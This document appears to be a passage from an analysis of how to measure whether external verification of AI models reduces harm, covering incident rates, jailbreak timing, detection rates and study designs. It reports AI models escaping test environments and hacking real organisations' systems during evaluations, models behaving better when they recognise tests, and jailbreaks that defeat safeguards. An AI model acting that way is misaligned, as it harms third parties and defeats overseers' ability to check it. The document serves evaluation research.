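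If one model causes 30 confirmed serious incidents in 10 million sessions and its successor causes 60 in 60 million, incidents have doubled but the rate has fallen from three per million to one. The lower rate might reflect better safety, or it might reflect a new free version that added 50 million short, low-risk chats, such as requests for recipes. Developers should therefore report agent sessions separately from chats, and sessions in which an agent can delete files or spend money separately from other agent sessions. They should also say when they changed their monitoring, because catching twice as many incidents would double the reported rate even if safety had not changed.

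Near misses should be counted separately from actual harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm. That definition suits a reporting system, because near misses are common enough to learn from before anyone gets hurt, but it is too broad for a single rate. More reports of near misses may mean more danger or just more willingness to report, and a manager with a target for reducing these reports can meet it by making reporting unpleasant.

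Measures also need to separate incidents by severity, because in a simple count a thousand wrong citations would outweigh one death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a usable scale that rates entries in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, each from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, which match experts' ratings about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. The scale can't fill gaps in the underlying reports, which people submit voluntarily, and it leaves out harm that builds up slowly over many events, such as lost jobs.

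### Timing how long safeguards last

Britain's AI Security Institute measures protection against misuse more directly, by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. The earlier model's safeguards took about 10 minutes to defeat, and the later model's took more than seven hours. The institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

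That is a large improvement, and it fits OpenAI's account of attacks on GPT-5 getting harder over the same year. Progress has been less obvious for hacking, where the institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The two results aren't directly comparable, because hacking safeguards have to allow a lot of legitimate security work that looks like hacking.

The number of hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards is easy to understand and rises quickly when a filter improves. It also depends on who the experts are, what access they have, and what they learned from the previous model. Good AI assistants could shorten the time even if the safeguards stayed the same, although real attackers would have those assistants too. A developer could lengthen it by banning the testers' accounts as they worked, unless the report counted bans as a separate layer of defence. A developer could also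 lengthen it by blocking so many requests that the model became useless to honest customers. The filter on the redeployed Fable 5 had a mild version of this problem with routine coding. Reports should therefore give the number of hours alongside the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse.

Finding a jailbreak can also take much longer than using one. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs only minutes to use it. How quickly the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability then matters more than how long the jailbreak took to find.

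### A small set worth publishing

Four of these measures would cover most of what a reader needs. Severity is more useful for grouping incidents than as a separate total, and the numbers of tests, findings and fixes serve better as background.

| Measure | How to report it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted flaws found, false alarms on clean models, and the interval | Flaws nobody thought to plant; whether the developer fixes anything |
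| Expert effort to defeat safeguards | Hours spent on the release version, including failed attempts, with the access given and the share of harmless requests refused | Misbehaviour without an attacker; attackers who copy a known method |
| Serious escaped flaws | Those found within six months of release, who found them, and whether any check covered that area | Flaws still undiscovered; how much damage each one did |
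| Confirmed incidents per million agent sessions | By severity and type of use, with near misses separate | Harm nobody reported or traced to the model; slow or very rare harms |

Evaluators could produce the first two measures before a release. The other two depend on the developer's logs, so someone outside the company would have to check a sample of the logs. The parties need to define all four measures before the results are in, because it would be easy to change what counts as "serious" afterwards.

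Publishing an evaluator's detection rate, the number of flaws it finds, and the number later found to have escaped it together makes each figure harder to manipulate. Suppose an evaluator finds half of all planted flaws in its trials, then finds 12 serious flaws in a new model, which the developer fixes. About 12 more should remain. If the developer reports after six months that no escaped flaws have been found, the most likely explanation is that nobody has searched thoroughly.

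## Estimating how much harm verification prevents

At present, comparing the models that outsiders checked with the models they didn't would give a misleading estimate of how much harm the checks prevent. The estimate could be too high or too low, because developers mostly decide for themselves whether to invite evaluators, evaluators concentrate on the most capable models, and companies that look harder for problems find more of them.

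### Why checked and unchecked models aren't comparable

Careful developers are more likely to volunteer for scrutiny, which makes it hard to estimate how much harm outside verification prevents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the result of a search through its own records, and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. A company that does this is probably careful in other ways too, so if its models cause less harm, outside evaluation may explain little of the difference.

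Differences in capability bias the comparison the other way if outsiders mostly check the stronger models. In a hypothetical group of 20 equally used models, ten are strong and ten are weak. Without outside checks, a strong model causes 10 serious incidents a year and a weak one causes 1. Checks cut both figures by 40%, to 6 and 0.6. If outsiders check nine of the strong models and only one of the weak ones, the checked models average 5.5 incidents each and the unchecked ones 1.9. The checked models average almost three times as many incidents even though the checks reduced incidents for every model checked.

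Real data would probably give a similar impression. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Anthropic also ranks high among the private companies. Both are large, famous and American, and the study warns that databases built on news coverage contain too many incidents from such companies. Because these two developers also have the fullest records of outside testing, a careless reader could conclude that testing causes incidents.

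### How reported incidents can rise while harm falls

A raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how many of those harms people report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody can interpret a trend in the count without separating these three factors.

Suppose outside checks reduce the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 70. The same evaluators also persuade the company to improve its monitoring, so the share of incidents it reports rises from 30% to 60%. Reported incidents then rise from 30 to 42, a 40% increase, even though actual incidents have fallen by 30%. Any new reporting share above about 43% would make reported incidents rise despite the improvement.

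Hospitals have had this problem for years. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues studied blood clots, which hospitals try to prevent with drugs and other measures. Hospitals with higher quality scores took these measures more often but also recorded more clots, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Hospitals that did more scans also found more clots, so a patient who chose the hospital with the fewest recorded clots might well have picked the one that did the fewest scans.

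The effect can be large. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of patients taking drugs to prevent blood clots after a severe head injury. The share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how closely doctors looked. That is a roughly fourfold difference, compared with the doubling in the example above.

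Anthropic's search of its records is a small AI example. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking test. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff found some that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Preparing for the outside inquiry had therefore helped raise the incident count by a third, although nothing new had happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is much better evidence than the first scan that few such cases remain undiscovered.

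A single disclosure can dominate the counts drawn from a public database. Mengesha and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from three composite reports in the 2025 entries, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

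Official counts, by contrast, can be too low. California's incident-reporting law didn't cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so a researcher who relied on the state's totals could miss one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

The best correction is to measure directly what share of serious incidents each company reports. An outside team could search a random sample of each company's logs, using the same method for all of them, and check what share of the serious incidents it finds were already on the company's list. If the share is 60%, then 42 reported incidents imply about 70 real ones. The team would need access to the logs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered users' accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, concludes that nobody can work out the true rate without developers'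 internal monitoring data.

### Four ways to make a fairer comparison

#### A lottery for deeper checks

An organiser could give every release the outside check it would have had anyway, then choose some at random for a deeper one, with several more weeks and access to internal documents. With enough releases, both groups would have similar proportions of careful developers and powerful models. No release would get less scrutiny than it does now, which answers most of the ethical objection, and evaluators are too scarce to examine every release in depth. The most convincing studies of factory audits and workplace inspections also used random assignment.

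The main difficulty is the small number of releases. They also aren't independent, since a developer that learns of a flaw in one model will usually fix it in the others. This makes the two groups more alike, so the trial would understate the benefit.

A trial could compare individual product features rather than whole releases. A developer could list the features it is about to launch, such as web browsing, payments or access to a user's files, and an outsider could choose at random which ones experts attack first. Twelve releases with ten features each would give 120 features to compare instead of 12 releases. But a trial of features can't show much about dangers that come from the model's own knowledge, such as skill in biology.

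Either version works only if the company monitors both groups equally closely after launch. Organisers would also have little existing work to copy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for trials of how AI affects people's performance, not of whether verification prevents harm.

#### Before and after a rule

New rules seldom reach every developer at once. Suppose a rule covers some developers from January, and their serious incidents fall from 4 per million agent sessions to 2, while incidents at other developers fall from 3 to 2. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, the rule reduced incidents by one per million sessions. Comparing each developer with its own past also cancels out constant differences, such as one company always reporting more incidents than its rivals.

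The White House accord offers a possible test, because its six signatories are due to have external auditors by 31 December 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. However, the signatories chose to join, and did so just after a bad summer. Sources told Mills that some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expected later incidents to be less severe. If they were right, incidents will be less severe in 2027 than in 2026 even if the auditors prevent no harm.

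State laws are hard to use for estimating how much harm verification prevents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. Developers generally sell the same model across the country, so comparing harm in California with harm in Texas would not show whether the laws work. A researcher would have to compare companies the laws cover with companies too small to be covered, and these differ in many other ways.

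In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Anyone who wants to know what those standards achieve has to start recording incidents before the standards take effect, using a definition of an incident that the new rules won't change.

A study that ends too soon could also give the wrong answer. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, explains that monitoring programmes can reduce infections while raising the number recorded. It cites a study in which better audits were associated with higher infection rates. In two papers that found a benefit from monitoring, the benefit was clearer after the fifth year. Few of the AI models in a five-year study would still be on sale at the end.

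#### Open-weight models as a comparison group

The federal framework for testing models before release exempts open-weight models, so they look like a ready-made comparison group of unchecked models. The advantage of using them is that the government set the exemption, so membership in the group doesn't depend on which companies chose to invite evaluators.

But the groups differ in almost everything else that affects harm. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August 2026 that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, so they should cause less of some kinds of harm even without checks. However, anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The number of incidents and the amount of use are largely unknown, because the developer has no logs from copies that other people run.

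The exempt group may also change. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government may review an open model later if its abilities jump. That would remove the most dangerous models from the comparison group just as they became useful to study. Xinhua also cites a report that developers and the White House might disagree about which closed models count as "most advanced". Closed models just below that line would make a much better comparison group than open ones, but outsiders can't identify them while the framework is secret.

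This design is the weakest of the four. It could perhaps support a modest claim about how the two groups change over time on the same tests, but not a claim about how much harm the framework prevents.

#### Retesting a random sample after release

An independent team could draw several releases at random each quarter, open ordinary customer accounts and spend 100 hours testing each model. Because the team looks equally hard at every model, the count no longer depends on how closely each company watches its own models. The team can start without new laws or access to logs, and it tests what customers actually receive.

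A study that tested a random sample of AI systems through ordinary user accounts would count flaws, many of which never hurt anyone. It also wouldn't show what happens inside the company, and random sampling wouldn't correct for developers having chosen whether to have a check.

Combining this with the lottery would fix that last problem. An organiser would assign deeper checks at random, and a separate team would retest every release without knowing which ones had received the deeper checks. This seems the most likely of the feasible designs to produce a believable answer within a year or two.

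### How many incidents a study needs

If outside checks halve serious incidents, a study needs about 46 expected incidents in the unchecked group and 23 in the checked group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes equal use in both groups and the usual two-sided 5% test.

If incidents are independent, the square root of their number has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many there are, and the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The study needs an expected difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, or about 1.98. The square roots of 46 and 23 are 6.78 and 4.80, which are just far enough apart.

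Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets nearly the same result from a different starting point. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 4,670 trials of each model to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. At those rates, the first model would give about 47 harmful answers and the second about 23.

Smaller effects need far more data:

| True reduction | Expected incidents, unchecked group | Expected incidents, checked group |
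|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 30% | 147 | 103 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 |
| 3% | about 17,200 | about 16,700 |

The last row matches the 3% fall in serious injuries in the study of randomly assigned federal workplace inspections. The 9% fall in the smaller Californian study is close to the 10% row. If AI checks work only about as well as the federal inspections, no study of serious AI incidents is likely to detect the benefit.

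A study could detect a halving of fairly common incidents. At a rate of three per million agent sessions, observing 46 incidents would take about 15 million sessions in each group. The combined design could also detect a halving. If retesters find an average of four serious flaws per release without a deeper check, 12 releases in each group would yield 48 flaws without the check and 24 with it, if the check halves the number.

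These numbers are minimums. If companies report only 30% of incidents, about 153 must occur to produce 46 reports. One flaw can also cause dozens of incidents, which aren't independent, so the study needs more of them. A researcher can partly avoid that problem by counting each flaw once.

### Forty releases without a catastrophe

Suppose outsiders check 40 releases and none leads to a catastrophe. If the true chance of catastrophe were 7.2% per release, there would still be a 5% chance of this record, since 0.928^40 is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence, the record is compatible with a rate as high as about 7% per release. Dividing three by the number of releases gives roughly the same limit.

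No one would accept a 7% chance of catastrophe from each new model. Lowering the upper limit on that risk to 1% would take 299 releases without a catastrophe. OpenAI documented seven models or updates in eleven weeks of 2026, and at that pace, about 33 a year, one company would need nine years. Even then, a 1% risk per release would mean a catastrophe roughly every three years.

Releases from the same company also share staff, methods and often the same underlying model, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 unrelated ones. Kaur's rough correction for test questions that come in families also applies here. If the 40 releases came from four developers and were only slightly correlated within each (0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical), they would provide about as much information as 21 independent releases. The limit would then be about 13%.

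A clean record is only weak evidence that checked models are safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each checked model has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. After 40 releases without a catastrophe, they should be about 55% confident in the lower figure. Unchecked models haven't caused a catastrophe so far either, so the record is no evidence that the checks made the difference.

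Waiting longer will not solve the problem either. By the calculation in the previous section, a study would need 46 catastrophes in the unchecked group to detect a halving of the number of catastrophes.

### Using near misses, detection rates and fixes instead

Since data on outcomes can't settle whether checks prevent catastrophes, detection rates, fixes and near misses have to carry the weight.

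Evidence of this kind can be much stronger than a clean record. Kaur considers a testing campaign that elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In the example above, forty clean releases changed the odds by a factor of only 1.2. But the 90% detection rate has to be measured on models known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish this rate. It will also be too high if real models recognise tests and behave better during them.

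The harm that checks prevent can be estimated roughly by multiplying three shares: the share of the risk that comes through routes evaluators examine, the share of flaws on those routes that they detect, and the share of detected flaws that the developer fixes. With invented values of 60%, 70% and 50%, checks would prevent 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of the harm. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, it would fall to about 0.8%.

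The 21% estimate is unreliable because nobody knows these shares well. Coverage of 20%, a detection rate of 35% and fixes for 14% of findings would reduce harm by about 1%. Values of 90%, 93% and 90% would reduce it by about 75%. Seeded flaws can narrow the range for detection, and dated records can narrow it for fixes. Coverage is the hardest to estimate because it depends on ways to cause a catastrophe that people haven't thought of. The estimate also assumes that an attacker who fails with one model doesn't switch to another.

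Anthropic's four incidents are a good example of a coverage failure. Claude was trying to find hidden pieces of information in practice hacking exercises. It was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't shown that its models would behave as badly as they did. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits, so a higher detection rate on its existing tests wouldn't have helped.

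Anthropic then built a simulated test from the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is progress on a known problem, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

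It is an assumption that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe. Kaur takes a rule from medicine that a substitute measure supports claims about a serious outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the relevant population. No one can yet check whether near misses predict AI catastrophes.

One reasonable argument for the assumption is that a model that ignores evidence and attacks real companies to finish an exercise has habits that could contribute to something much worse, so reducing those habits ought to help. However, while Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide what it did, a model that concealed its actions might produce few visible near misses before a catastrophe. A developer could eliminate the visible ones without affecting that danger. Near misses are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of deliberate deception.

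### Delay, false reassurance and accidents during testing

Checks have downsides, and an estimate of their benefit should subtract these. Delay is the easiest to quantify. The June 2026 executive order, for example, allows 30 days for government tests. If an unsafe release would do 100 times as much damage as a 30-day delay, a check that always causes that delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an unsafe release by more than one percentage point. If the ratio is only 10, the check has to lower the chance by more than ten points. People who disagree about compulsory checks may be disagreeing about this ratio, which nobody has measured.

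False reassurance is harder to detect and could do more harm. Suppose a check lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 6%. Reassured, the developer connects the model to more sensitive systems, where a flaw would do twice as much damage. Expected harm then rises by a fifth, because 6% × 2 is a fifth more than 10% × 1. A study should therefore record whether developers loosen other safeguards after a good result.

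Testing can also cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking evaluations of a kind it runs before releases. An outside partner had built the test environments, and the models' usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic also refers to a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Any study of verification should count these incidents as harm caused by testing, even though the models' customers were not involved.

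### Deciding in advance what would count

Supporters of outside checks could explain almost any result after the fact. They could attribute a rise in reported incidents to better monitoring and a fall to the checks working. Opponents could find equally convenient explanations. Agreeing on what each result would mean before the data arrive would prevent this. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, and other people could defend different ones.

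| Evidence | Counts for verification | Counts against | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery of deeper checks, with equal monitoring | Fewer serious incidents per million sessions; the 95% interval excludes no effect | The interval excludes any reduction of 20% or more | The interval includes both no effect and a halving |
| Blind retests after release, with deeper checks assigned by lot | Half as many serious flaws or fewer in the more deeply checked releases, with at least 70 found in total | As many or more, with at least 70 found in total | Too few flaws in either group, or unequal access |
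| New rule that covers some developers first | Their incident rate falls clearly further than other developers' over several years | It falls no further, with stable monitoring and enough incidents to show a difference | Reported incidents rise in the first year, or definitions change |
| Planted flaws | Evaluators find at least 70 of 100 and flag under 10% of clean models | They find under 40 of 100, or flag clean models as often as flawed ones | Only ten flaws, or flaws that don't work |
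| Fixes | Evaluators confirm fixes for most serious findings in the version customers get | A complete record shows that most serious findings remain at release | Developers don't publish what they did |
| Near misses | They become rarer in random samples of logs, per million sessions | They become no rarer despite years of deep checks | Voluntary reports rise or fall |
| Catastrophes | No realistic result | A catastrophe through a route that evaluators had examined and judged safe | None in 40 releases |
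| Delay | The harm prevented is worth more than the delay, at a ratio agreed beforehand | The delay costs more than the harm prevented | Nobody recorded the planned release date |
| False reassurance and testing accidents | Developers keep other safeguards in place, and tests harm no outsiders | Loosened safeguards or accidents outweigh the harm prevented | Nobody kept track of either |
| Raw incident totals, checked models against unchecked | No possible result | No possible result | Every result |
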